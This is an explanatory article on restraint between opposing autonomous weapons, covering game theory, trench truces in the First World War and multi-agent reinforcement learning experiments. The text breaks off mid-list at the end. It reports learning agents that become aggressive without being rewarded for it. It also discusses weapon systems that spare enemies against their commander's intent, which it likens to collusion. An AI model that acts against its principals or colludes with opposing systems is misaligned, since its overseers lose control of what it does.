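# Cooperation and Restraint Between Opposing Autonomous Weapons

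## What restraint between opposing weapons means and when it can pay

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. When both sides in a war use such weapons, the machines will sometimes meet, and either side may have reason to want its machine to hold fire. Restraint means using no force, or less force than the system could use. Cooperation between opponents is a narrower term. It means that both sides show restraint, that each side's restraint depends on what the other does, and that both are better off than if they had fought. No two armies have yet fought a war mainly with autonomous forces, so the evidence comes from related cases, such as the truces between trenches in the First World War, simulated conflicts, war games and the drone war over Ukraine. Much of the reasoning is based on one simple game from game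 theory.

American policy defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy, revised in January 2023, describes a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That includes weapons whose operator watches and can override them, which is close to what academics call a human "on the loop", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A drone whose remote operator makes the targeting decisions falls outside the definition. A weapon can be autonomous without using any AI, as the Turkish outlet Anews points out.

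In September 2026 a group of government experts, meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on its own wording. The text, which Aurel Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the operator. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the text is non-binding. The group's chair read it broadly, telling delegates, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that a system's capability matters rather than its purpose, and that a weapon still qualifies if people name only a category of targets and the system picks the objects within it. Because the text refers to loss of life, a literal reading seems to exclude an interceptor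 that could only ever bring down uncrewed aircraft, while the American wording includes it.

### Weapons and advisers

AI can face AI in weapons, which may have only seconds to engage, and in decision systems, which advise a commander or, in many experiments, act as one. In their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish narrow AI tools inside weapons from future systems that might advise or negotiate in high-stakes military decisions. They worry that AI in command systems could cause rapid, unintended escalation, but they also suggest that a robust system might weigh more information than a human staff can and avoid some of the misjudgments that make human conflicts worse.

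Some products join the two levels. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. But restraint at one level does not necessarily carry over to the other. An adviser may recommend a pause while interceptors already in the air keep attacking, so a language model's choice of a peaceful option in a written crisis scenario is weak evidence of how a homing drone will behave.

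### Four reasons for not firing

Suppose two armed drones from opposing sides pass each other and neither fires. They may have been unable to, because their sensors missed the other drone or they were out of ammunition.

Another is that a rule forbade it. The US Department of Defense, in the older text of its directive, required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not pick new targets by themselves after losing their link to the operator. A drone under that rule holds fire whatever the enemy does. (The rules are fairly loose where machines meet machines. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles from senior review, provided they target equipment and not people.)

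The drones may also be reciprocating, each holding fire because the other side has done so and ready to shoot if the other side does. This is tacit restraint if it arises from conduct alone, without messages. Or the two sides may have agreed not to shoot. Only reciprocity and agreement are cooperation between opponents, because a drone with a broken sensor or an unconditional rule against firing would hold fire even if the enemy were shooting.

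An observer who sees only that a drone has not fired cannot tell these cases apart. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) makes the general point that different mechanisms often produce the same behaviour in AI agents, so an experimenter has to change the conditions until the mechanisms would lead to different behaviour. One of its designs varies whether the other agent will learn what the first one chose, since an agent that cooperates in the hope of getting something back has less reason to do so in secret. With weapons, an obvious test is to have the opponent open fire. The reciprocating drone will fire back, while the drone with the broken sensor and the drone under an unconditional rule will not.

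The test is harder to interpret when a state keeps an agreement by writing a rule into its weapons, because the state is then cooperating through machines that only follow the rule.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Fujimoto and Benz, following the economist Thomas Schelling, base arms control on the premise that adversaries can share an interest in avoiding some outcomes. If war were zero-sum, with one side's gain always equal to the other's loss, no outcome could be better for both sides, and they would have no shared reason for restraint.

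The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which attacking is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety tests built on classic games, applies it to the arms race, with a defence minister and a rival each choosing between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. The model also fits a single encounter, with payoffs such as these:

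| | B holds | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A attacks** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 5 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 0 by holding and 1 by attacking. So A does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore attack, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both held.

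The numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends only on their order, which may differ in real encounters. If shooting down a cheap drone uses up a scarce missile and gains almost nothing, holding fire is the better choice and requires no cooperation. If one side needs a breakthrough this week and would lose the war if the front stayed quiet, it may prefer mutual attack to mutual restraint, in which case no agreement to hold fire would benefit both sides.

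### When the same sides meet again

Repeated encounters can change the result. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that the same sides meet again after this encounter. Suppose B follows a policy of permanent retaliation, holding until A attacks and then attacking in every later encounter. A can compare two plans.

- If A always holds, it expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ).
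- If A attacks now, it gets 5 once and then 1 each time, because B now attacks and A's best reply is to attack too. That gives 5 + δ + δ² + …, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Holding is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which is 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ. Therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Postponing the attack doesn't help A, since it would face the same comparison later. Attacking gains A 2 points today (5 instead of 3) and loses it 2 points in every later encounter (1 instead of 3). Attacking therefore no longer raises A's expected total once A expects at least one more encounter, which is the case when δ is 0.5 or higher. Holding is worth 30 points and attacking 14 at δ = 0.9, while at δ = 0.2 holding is worth 3.75 and attacking 5.25.

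This makes restraint possible but not certain. If both sides always attack, neither has a reason to stop, because a side that held fire alone would get 0. The threshold for δ also rises with the payoff for attacking a restrained enemy. If that payoff were 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.75. If both sides know which encounter is the last, neither has a reason to hold fire in it, so neither has a reason to hold fire in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

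The policy also depends on B's threat being believable, and automation can help make it so. Hammond and colleagues cite Perimeter, the "Dead Hand" system that the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. That guarantee made the threat credible but also left little chance of calling off the launch.

Permanent retaliation is a bad policy for machines that make mistakes, since one misread shot ends restraint for good. Hammond and colleagues also describe such a mistake from the Iraq war in 2003, when an automated US missile-defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it and did not intervene.

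A milder policy is tit-for-tat, which means holding back first and then copying the opponent's last move. It lets an offender return to restraint, but it requires a higher δ. Against tit-for-tat, A can attack once, hold fire during the punishment and then resume the truce. A then gets 5 followed by 0 instead of 3 followed by 3, so continued restraint is worthwhile only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. When both sides use tit-for-tat, a single mistaken attack still leads them to take turns attacking each other.

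### Who the player is

The calculation assumes that A and B will both be there for the next encounter, but a one-way attack drone never will be. Its own δ is zero, so if the drone were the player, attacking would always be its best move. A destroyed drone also cannot retaliate.

If one program flies ten thousand drones, it will probably face the same enemy again tomorrow, so its δ may be close to 1. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether the player is the single drone, the software shared by the fleet, or the state that owns both. Perrault and Wilder see the same problem in AI agents generally. Developers can copy, branch and retrain an agent, so it may have no unique future self. They argue that cooperation through repeated encounters is harder to establish if agents give no weight to the reputation of their later continuations.

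If the fleet is treated as the player, it also has to find out about the attack. A drone that disappears behind heavy jamming may leave no record of what destroyed it. Suppose the fleet learns of an attack only with probability q. The attacker still gains 2 points today, but its expected later loss shrinks to q × 2 × δ/(1 − δ). The loss is at least as large as the gain when δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). The minimum δ is therefore 0.5 when the fleet learns of every attack and 0.8 when it learns of only one in four.

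The fleet must also identify which enemy attacked. Sari observes that in a networked system, the nodes that spot, validate and strike a target can each change with circumstances. It may then be unclear even which combination of parts made up "the weapon" that attacked.

The state is the natural player in an agreement because it can sign commitments and remember violations for years. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, it is the weapons' "principal", the actor on whose behalf an agent acts. But the state can also replace a fleet's software overnight, so months of quiet behaviour by one version are poor evidence of how the next will behave. This weakens any restraint that rests on a fleet's record.

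If both sides used nearly identical software, each program might infer that the other will choose as it does, leaving only two possible outcomes, 3 for both or 1 for both. Holding would then be the better choice even in a single encounter. Hammond and colleagues connect this argument to evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. The usual objection is that choosing to hold doesn't *cause* the opponent to hold, so causal decision theory recommends attacking. The argument also seems to have limited application to enemy weapons, because militaries have good reason to hide their software from each other. Even with similar software, an agent that helps copies only because they share its goals should stop when their interests diverge, as Perrault and Wilder note, and in war they have diverged.

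### Welcome to whom?

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is failure between agents that have the same goal. In one experiment, they trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Under these rules, drivers in the two countries make way for emergency vehicles on opposite sides of the road. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Two enemy patrol boats that shared the goal of avoiding a collision could fail in the same way.

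Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Here the word means any result that could be changed to make one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual attack in the prisoner's dilemma is an example, because each side gets 1 when both could have had 3. Collusion is cooperation that a third party has reason not to want, typically secret and at that party's expense. The standard example is pricing algorithms, which can learn to keep prices high without their developers intending it.

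Restraint between enemy weapons can be both a remedy for conflict and a form of collusion. People in general may well welcome it, although two fleets that spare each other could still both bomb towns. But a commander who sends a drone to clear the sky before an assault will consider it defective if it spares enemy drones. If it learned to spare them because that reduced its own losses, the infantry below may suffer casualties as a result. Generals in the First World War similarly complained that their own soldiers were sparing the enemy.

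## Trench truces in the First World War

Opposing units on the Western Front, a line of trenches about five hundred miles long through France and Belgium, often held fire without orders, and sometimes against them. Historians call this the live-and-let-live system. The main history of it is *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980) by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, who used diaries, letters and reminiscences covering nearly all of the 57 British divisions, plus a smaller amount of French and German material. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used Ashworth's findings in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) to argue that even enemies can cooperate if they expect to keep meeting.

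The truces were common, but most of the front was not in a truce most of the time. Yvonne Chiu (2019) reports in *Conspiring with the Enemy* that some form of truce occurred in about a third of all trench tours (a tour being a unit's stint in the line). Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, cite Ashworth's estimate that truces existed about a quarter of the time. The two figures measure different things, because Chiu's counts any tour that had even one quiet spell.

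### How units held fire

The first months of the war were mobile and very bloody. Once the lines stopped moving, quiet spells began to form around tasks that both armies had to do. Each side brought up its rations after dark, and by November 1914 a British non-commissioned officer noted that the ration parties had grown careless and were laughing and talking on their way back. Either side could have shelled the other's supply road, but it would then have lost its own rations. Heavy rain also led to quiet spells because it made serious attacks nearly impossible, and the troops sometimes continued to hold their fire when the weather improved.

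Some early truces were open. At Christmas 1914 about 100,000 British and German soldiers unofficially stopped fighting, and in the following months units arranged local truces by shouts or signals. These truces were so visible that headquarters could easily suppress them. It court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, and spoken agreements became rare, though tacit restraint continued.

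The soldiers now had to spare the enemy while appearing to fight him. They aimed high or fired into no man's land, the ground between the trenches. Patrols chose routes on which they wouldn't meet. Gunners shelled the same spot at the same time every day so that the other side could keep away. Axelrod quotes an account of a British colonel who worked out the German schedule within a day or two and could then walk towards a place under fire, knowing that the shelling would stop before he got there. A few curious Germans crawled out shortly before seven each evening to watch the British shell burst. Headquarters still received reports of ammunition used. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land.

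A deliberate miss could also be a threat. German snipers picked spots on cottage walls and fired at them until they had cut a hole. Artillery on both sides placed a few accurate shots where they did no harm. Chiu describes exchanges in which each side repeatedly "just missed", which kept the truce going and showed the enemy that the shooter could have hit them. This let each side distinguish restraint from an inability to fight, which mattered because an enemy who mistook restraint for weakness would have had good reason to attack.

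If one side broke the pattern, the other hit back, often two or three times as hard. A British officer wrote that his men did not fire rifle grenades unless the Germans became particularly noisy, because three came back for every one they sent. Infantry could not easily reach enemy artillery. Northcott and Alexandrova recount Ashworth's finding that infantry instead persuaded their own gunners to shell the opposing infantry, who then pressed their gunners to stop.

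Battalions also rotated about every eight days, which might have ended a truce each time. The outgoing men explained the local arrangements to their replacements, so a truce could continue in the same stretch of trench after the men there had changed.

### Raids ordered from above

Headquarters could order a big attack and see whether it happened, but between attacks it had little idea who was shooting to kill. Raids gave it a way to check. Parties of ten to two hundred men entered the enemy's trenches with orders to kill or capture. A successful raid produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties, so either way headquarters had evidence that the soldiers could not fake.

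Raids made retaliation unpredictable. The unit that had raided knew the enemy would retaliate but not when or where, and the unit that had been raided didn't know whether more raids would follow. Headquarters also decided how large the retaliation would be, so the men at the front could no longer let an exchange of attacks die down. Soldiers understood this. Ashworth found a short story by a trench fighter in which a British soldier visits the Germans with a stray dog and some money, hoping one of them will volunteer as a prisoner. They refuse, but offer a newly dead body if the British call off the raid and promise to bury it decently.

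According to Axelrod, the British command adopted raids to show its French allies that it was doing its part, raise morale and wear the Germans down, not to end the truces. Northcott and Alexandrova point out that most of the front was not in a truce even before raiding increased, and that some truces collapsed because of tunnelling under enemy trenches or friction between frontline troops and the rest of their own army, rather than raids.

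### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axelrod takes the battalion, about a thousand men, as the typical player. It covered enough of the line for the enemy to hold it responsible for any shot from that sector, and it was small enough to control its own men. He argues that its payoffs had the order of a prisoner's dilemma. Killing enemy soldiers weakened a unit that the battalion might have to fight later, so in the short run it was better off shooting whether or not the enemy was shooting. Both battalions still preferred a quiet sector to one in which both suffered. Trench warfare kept them opposite each other for long periods, and each could see what the other did and readily punish it, so holding fire until provoked became worthwhile.

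Only the units at the front stood to benefit from mutual restraint. The Allied command expected Germany to run out of men first, so it counted equal losses as a gain, which made the war close to zero-sum at that level.

Joanne Gowa disputed the payoffs in her review of Axelrod's book, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986). The statistician Andrew Gelman reached a similar view in *Methodology as ideology* (2008) and argued it most fully with Basbøll in *When do stories work* (2014). In their account, a soldier was safest if he stayed down and did not shoot, because firing could make him a target. He therefore gave up no immediate gain by holding fire, which was already his best choice, and his commanders had to change the situation to make him fight. In support, they mention S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only a quarter of American soldiers in a position to fire in the Second World War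 did so, but they add that Marshall may have made it up. Gelman concedes in a post for Good Authority that he has no special knowledge of the First World War and is working from the same history as Axelrod.

The objection matters because the two accounts imply different requirements for restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint depends on future encounters, some memory of past ones and a believable threat of retaliation. If staying down is the safest choice anyway, restraint depends only on commanders not pressing soldiers to attack.

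A British staff officer touring the line saw German soldiers walking about within rifle range while the British ignored them. Soldiers staying under cover would explain a silent trench quite well, but it doesn't explain this restraint. A hidden British sniper could have shot one of the Germans with little immediate risk. The risk was later retaliation, which is the kind of deterrent Axelrod's account requires. Probably some sectors were quiet because soldiers stayed under cover, and others became quiet enough for soldiers to walk in the open, where restraint had to depend more on reciprocity.

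Northcott and Alexandrova argue more broadly that the game explains little even if the payoffs fit. If both sides had played tit-for-tat, there would have been no breaches, but breaches were common. The game also doesn't explain why one sector had a truce and the next did not. Ashworth explains this by showing that truces occurred overwhelmingly between non-elite units, which had different attitudes and incentives from elite ones. The soldiers also understood reciprocity well without game theory.

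This criticism seems right if the game is meant as a complete explanation, but it does less to weaken the narrower claim that lasting contact made the truces possible. The truces spread after the front stopped moving, and Chiu, who is also sceptical of purely game-theoretic accounts, thinks the rigid and transparent structure of trench warfare made this kind of cooperation unusually easy.

### Fellow feeling

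Chiu attributes the truces to self-interest and empathy. Most of the men were conscripts with little at stake in the war. Many came to feel they had more in common with the soldiers opposite than with the officers who sent them on hopeless missions.

In one incident, men from a British unit and the Saxons facing them were standing on their parapets when a salvo of shells arrived, and everyone took cover. A German then climbed back up and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod takes this as moral regret, not just an attempt to avoid retaliation. He suggests that long cooperation changed the payoffs themselves, because the two sides had begun to care about each other's welfare. But by apologizing, the German also let the British know that the men opposite had not fired and did not want to end the truce. The incident therefore doesn't show whether he acted out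 of sympathy or self-interest.

Single encounters are better evidence that soldiers show restraint even when they expect nothing in return. Chiu describes Franz Stigler, a German pilot in the Second World War who came across a badly damaged American bomber. Its crew were tending their wounded, and he spared the plane and escorted it to safer airspace at great risk to himself. He had no reason to expect the crew to repay him, so the logic of repeated games doesn't explain his restraint. Chiu says such cases are rare.

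Feelings could also work against restraint. Once the raids began, soldiers felt obliged to avenge dead comrades, and each act of revenge gave the other side a reason for another. This made a broken truce hard to restore, even where both units would have been safer with it.

### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

The salvo on the parapets did not restart the fighting, partly because someone could explain it. Machines that follow tit-for-tat cannot explain a mistake. Suppose two of them make ten exchanges a second, with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual attack, and 5 for the attacker and 0 for the other in a one-sided attack). Each machine misfires in 0.1% of exchanges, attacking when its rule requires holding, or the reverse.

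The chance that at least one machine errs in a given exchange is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002. On average, the first error comes after about 500 exchanges, or 50 seconds.

After one mistaken attack, the machines take turns attacking until the next error, and each averages 2.5, halfway between 5 and 0. If the machine that was due to attack holds instead, both return to holding. If the machine that was due to hold attacks instead, both keep attacking until another error starts the turn-taking again.

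An error during peace or mutual attack leads to turn-taking, and an error during turn-taking is equally likely to lead to peace or mutual attack. Because errors are equally frequent in all three patterns, the machines spend on average half their time taking turns to attack, a quarter at peace and a quarter in mutual attack.

| Pattern | Share of exchanges | Average payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|
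| Both hold | 1/4 | 3 |
| They take turns attacking | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Both attack | 1/4 | 1 |

The long-run average is 0.75 + 1.25 + 0.25 = 2.25, compared with 3 without errors. Better engineering can make errors rarer, but it doesn't change this average. With a tenth as many errors, the first would come after about 500 seconds instead of 50.

The result is worse if the machines only ever err by attacking. They then reach mutual attack after about two and a half minutes on average (50 seconds to the first error and another 100 to the error that locks them into it) and never leave it, so each gets 1 for as long as they keep playing.

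Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who study the mathematics of evolution, proposed a fix called generous tit-for-tat. The machine still answers restraint with restraint, but it randomly leaves some attacks unanswered. With these payoffs, it should leave one in three unanswered. A mistaken attack then leads to two retaliatory attacks on average, so the fighting lasts about 0.3 seconds. Each machine attacks in roughly 0.3% of exchanges, and its average payoff is about 2.997.

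Why not forgive more? Let g be the chance of forgiveness. An opponent who attacks once on purpose gains 2 points immediately, getting 5 instead of 3. If it then holds, it faces retaliation with probability 1 − g and loses 3 points when that happens. The attack doesn't pay as long as

3(1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3.

A machine that forgave half of all attacks would encourage more. The limit is one in three when the encounter is nearly certain to continue, and a little lower otherwise. Forgiveness also scores worse against an enemy that always attacks. A machine that forgives one in three attacks averages about 0.67 against such an enemy, while plain tit-for-tat gets close to 1.

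The trenches had their own protection against escalating errors, even though retaliation was usually harsher than tit-for-tat. Axelrod thinks the side that started a quarrel would often accept the heavier reply instead of doubling it again, and many of the shots missed anyway. Two machines that both applied the three-for-one custom literally would lack this protection. They would answer one stray shot with 3 shots, then 9, then 27. If each reply took a tenth of a second, the tenth would come one second after the stray shot and consist of 59,049 shots.

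### A model with a commander in it

*Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (Becchetti, Salustri and Solferino, March 2026) models the generals, whom the calculations so far leave out. The players are a command authority and the frontline units of two opposing armies. Units meet in random pairs and choose truce or attack. They imitate success, so the choices that work better become more common over time. The command authority sets the level of enforcement, e, a penalty on every unit that chooses a truce.

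The model is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so each side wants to hold fire if the other does and attack if the other attacks. In the model, a soldier who has been in long contact with the enemy gets more from mutual restraint (R) than from attacking a passive enemy (V), but he would still rather fight back (P) than be the only one holding fire (S). This fits Axelrod's remark that cooperation changed the soldiers' payoffs, and it is closer to Gowa's side of the argument because soldiers are no longer tempted to shoot at a quiet enemy.

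If a share p of units keep the truce, choosing truce is better than attacking when

p(R − V) − (1 − p)(P − S) > e.

With R = 5, V = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the condition becomes 3p − 1 > e. With no enforcement (e = 0), peace spreads to all units if more than a third of them start out keeping the truce. Otherwise, fighting spreads to all of them. At e = 1, the required share is two thirds. Once e exceeds R − V, which is 2, even a universal truce collapses. If punishment is already close to that threshold, a commander can therefore end a truce by increasing it slightly.

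Whether he wants to depends on his own payoff. He gains α if the front is fighting, and enforcement costs him (c/2)e². In the simplest case, where he gets nothing from enforcement itself, leaving the truce alone is worth 0. Breaking it means raising e just past R − V, so war is worth it to him when

α > (c/2)(R − V)².

With the numbers above, that means α > 2c. This is the "endless war" case in Becchetti and colleagues' paper, where conflict is valuable to the commander and enforcement is easy, so he keeps the war going although the soldiers would prefer a truce. The fighting would continue even after the punishment stopped, because a unit that holds fire while all the others attack gets S instead of P, so no unit has a reason to stop first.

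Commanders may also benefit from enforcement as such, through prestige or control over resources. The model gives this benefit a weight β, and if β/c is greater than R − V, the commander enforces hard enough to destroy the truce even when the war itself is worth nothing to him. (The paper states that peace is always preferred when α = 0, but that does not follow from its formulas in this case.)

The model is theoretical, and none of its quantities are estimated from a real war. The paper names Ukraine as an example of endless war but doesn't measure what either command gains from fighting or the resources it spends on enforcement. The model's random pairing also leaves out the long contact between the same two units that mattered so much in the trenches. Its analysis of the commander starts from an existing truce, so it can explain how a truce ends but not how the ration parties and the rain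 got one started. Raids still fit the model fairly well because they gave headquarters an easy and reliable way to make units fight, even if the British command did not foresee what that would do to the truces.

### Which conditions would carry over to machines

Two autonomous forces on either side of a static front could easily face each other for a long time, as the trench battalions did, and they would be able to retaliate at once. They could also preserve an arrangement through any number of replacements by copying the software, whereas a battalion relied on a few words from the men it was replacing. Firing at the same empty field at seven every evening is trivial to program, and a program on the other side could learn the schedule as the British colonel did.

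It's less clear that either side could interpret the other's conduct. The snipers' holes in the cottage walls worked because people on the other side recognised them as a demonstration. A drone that narrowly misses may have missed deliberately, or its guidance may be jammed, and the opposing software has to classify the event in a fraction of a second. Neither side could explain a mistake, as the Saxon on the parapet did, unless the designers had provided a channel for it.

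The biggest difference is who wanted the restraint. The soldiers held fire because they wanted to live, and they could hide it from headquarters. A drone won't try to survive unless its designers give survival some weight. Its owner can check its records after each mission, if it returns or transmits them, and can change its rules without a court martial. In Becchetti and colleagues' terms, c is then close to zero, and almost any value the commander places on fighting is enough to end a truce. Restraint against the commander's wishes, as in the trenches, would be very hard to sustain.

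Fellow feeling would mostly disappear too, although distance alone doesn't remove it. In *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, an article for the Institute for Advanced Study, Chiu writes that American drone operators, who may follow a target's ordinary life for days before killing him, are often uneasy about the work. An autonomous weapon may operate with nobody watching. It would also have no desire for revenge, so if both commanders wanted to restore a truce after it broke down, the machines would be less of an obstacle than the men in the trenches were after the raids.

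## Learning agents that can attack one another over resources

The soldiers who kept the trench truces had no orders to do so, but they understood what they stood to gain. A learning program starts without that understanding. In the studies below, researchers put several programs in a simulated world and give each one a score to increase, but don't instruct them to attack or to hold fire. The researchers then watch whether the programs fight.

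### How a program learns to attack

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to repeat those that earn a higher score, called the reward. Most of the programs here use a form of it called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate of the total reward that each action will lead to in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random to find out what happens. After each action it revises the estimate:

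new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward now + γ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, and γ is the discount factor, the weight the program gives to rewards one step later.

Suppose a program shoots a rival and so removes it from a field of apples. The shot earns nothing, but the program already estimates that being alone in the field is worth 10 apples. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, its estimate for the shot rises from 0 to 0.99 after the first success and to 1.88 after the second, and further successes move it towards 9.9. The estimate for turning to face the rival also rises, because turning leads to the shot. If these estimates exceed the ones for picking apples, the program starts seeking out its rival to shoot it.

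When several programs learn at once, each treats the others as part of its surroundings, without reasoning about what they are learning. But as each program learns, it changes which actions work best for the others. For example, shooting at a rival wastes more time once the rival has learned to dodge.

### Apples and a beam

The best-known early experiment is a game called Gathering, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two players on a grid earn one point for each apple they collect, and each apple grows back after a set time. Either player can fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice disappears for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

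After 40 million steps of training, the players fired often where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful and hits removed the rival only briefly. These differences appeared early, and when the rate of fire changed with further training, it nearly always rose.

Scarcity gives players a reason to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that aiming and hitting takes 10 steps, during which the shooter picks nothing, and that the rival then disappears for 25 steps. If apples are scarce, each player might pick 0.1 apples per step when sharing the field and 0.2 when alone. The shooter then gives up 1 apple during the attack and picks 2.5 extra while the rival is gone. If apples grow back faster than one player can pick them, the player collects just as many with the rival present, so the attack gains nothing.

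Leibo and colleagues also matched peaceful and aggressive players against each other and put their scores in a payoff table. When the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Against an aggressor, fighting back scored better than staying peaceful, because two aggressors took turns removing each other and each got some time alone with the apples.

Larger neural networks made the players more aggressive. The paper's explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two hunters earned more by catching their prey together. Larger networks made these hunters more cooperative, because cooperation was the harder skill. In both games, more capable learners were better at whichever behaviour was harder, so capability did not make them more peaceful or more aggressive in general. With weapons, the designers supply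 the ability to shoot, and the harder skill may well be telling a restrained enemy from a dangerous one.

Players that gave more weight to the future (a higher δ) also attacked more, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a higher δ favours restraint. In Gathering, an attacker spends time aiming before it gets any benefit, so a patient player finds attacking more attractive. Each player also chose its action only from what it could see at that moment, so it had no record of earlier attacks to retaliate for. Patience seems to help restraint only if the other side can remember an attack and retaliate.

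Researchers still use the game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) includes Gathering as a test for players whose rules a language model has written.

### When the apples run out

In Gathering, apples always grow back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples remained, as it does in fish stocks. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if more than four others are nearby, a 1% chance if there are only one or two, and no chance if there are none. A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps and, as in Gathering, earns the attacker no direct reward.

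The study defines several measures of how the group is doing. Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step, meaning those not currently removed by a beam:

peace = (N × T − total steps that agents spend removed) / T

where N is the number of agents and T the length of the episode. If each of 12 agents is out four times in 1,000 steps, the group loses 12 × 4 × 25 = 1,200 agent-steps, and peace is 10.8 instead of 12. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. It is about 500 if they collect evenly over 1,000 steps and about 250 if they strip the field in the first half.

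Training went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful and the agents stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit, so peace rose. Then they became so good at harvesting that they wiped out the apples partway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned that removing a rival when apples were scarce left more for the shooter, and they gradually began to attack when apples were more abundant too. Peace fell steadily, but sustainability and the total harvest recovered to slightly above their original levels because removed agents could not harvest. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents kept depleting the field.

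The early peace arose because aiming took time and gained the agents nothing, not because opponents cooperated. Each agent did better without the beam, whatever the others did. This resembles Gelman's account of the trenches, in which soldiers held fire because shooting did not benefit them. The peace among the agents ended as soon as using the beam became beneficial. Late in training, agents that used the beam outscored those that did not, however many others were using it, although the group as a whole did best when seven agents refrained.

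In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It learned to guard a small territory and drive the other eleven out. Inside, it harvested sustainably and collected more apples than the others did. The unarmed agents generally depleted the rest of the map. The peace measure could be misleading here because it counts hits but not threats. If the unarmed agents all learned to stay away from the armed one, the score would be perfect, but only the unarmed agents would be showing restraint, because they had no weapon.

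### Borders without negotiation

Agents that are all armed can still divide territory among themselves. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 simulated environments for testing how trained agents behave with partners they have never met. In its Territory games, players claim walls by painting them. The paint dries after 25 steps, and each dry wall then has a 1% chance per step of rewarding its owner. Two hits from a beam permanently remove a player and leave its walls unclaimed. Two hits on a wall destroy it, so nobody can earn rewards from it again.

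In the version called Inside Out, five players enter a maze from its edges. The layout changes every time, so they cannot memorise a border. To score well, they have to establish one quickly, only through where they paint and how they react to a neighbour's paint. A player can also provoke a neighbour by throwing paint across a shared wall to claim the other side, which is less aggressive than using the beam.

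Another version, Rooms, gives each player an obvious territory at the start. Keeping to it is easy, but one invasion can lead to others. A player that invades another room leaves its own undefended, which gives a neighbour a reason to move in and leave its own room open too. Agapiou and colleagues expect that even a harmless player could start this chain. In one test scenario, a bot does nothing, and whoever removes it gains land but may then hold too much to defend, which gives the others a reason to invade.

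The opponent bots were also trained with reinforcement learning, and they behave very differently from one another. One group claims moderate territories, mostly tolerates its neighbours and sometimes fights back. Another attacks constantly, although it was never rewarded for attacking. It became aggressive by learning alongside training partners that were rewarded for it.

### Ending invasions by vote

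In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) tried to stop such invasions using Thomas Hobbes's idea that people escape constant war by submitting to a sovereign. In Long's Civilization Game, four players take turns moving on a 4 × 4 grid and claim the squares they cross. On its turn, a player earns a point for each square it holds. A player gains 10 points for invading another's square and loses 25 for being invaded, so if two players invade each other once, each loses 15. Ordinary Q-learners kept invading anyway and did little better than players that moved at random.

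Long then added three mechanisms at once:

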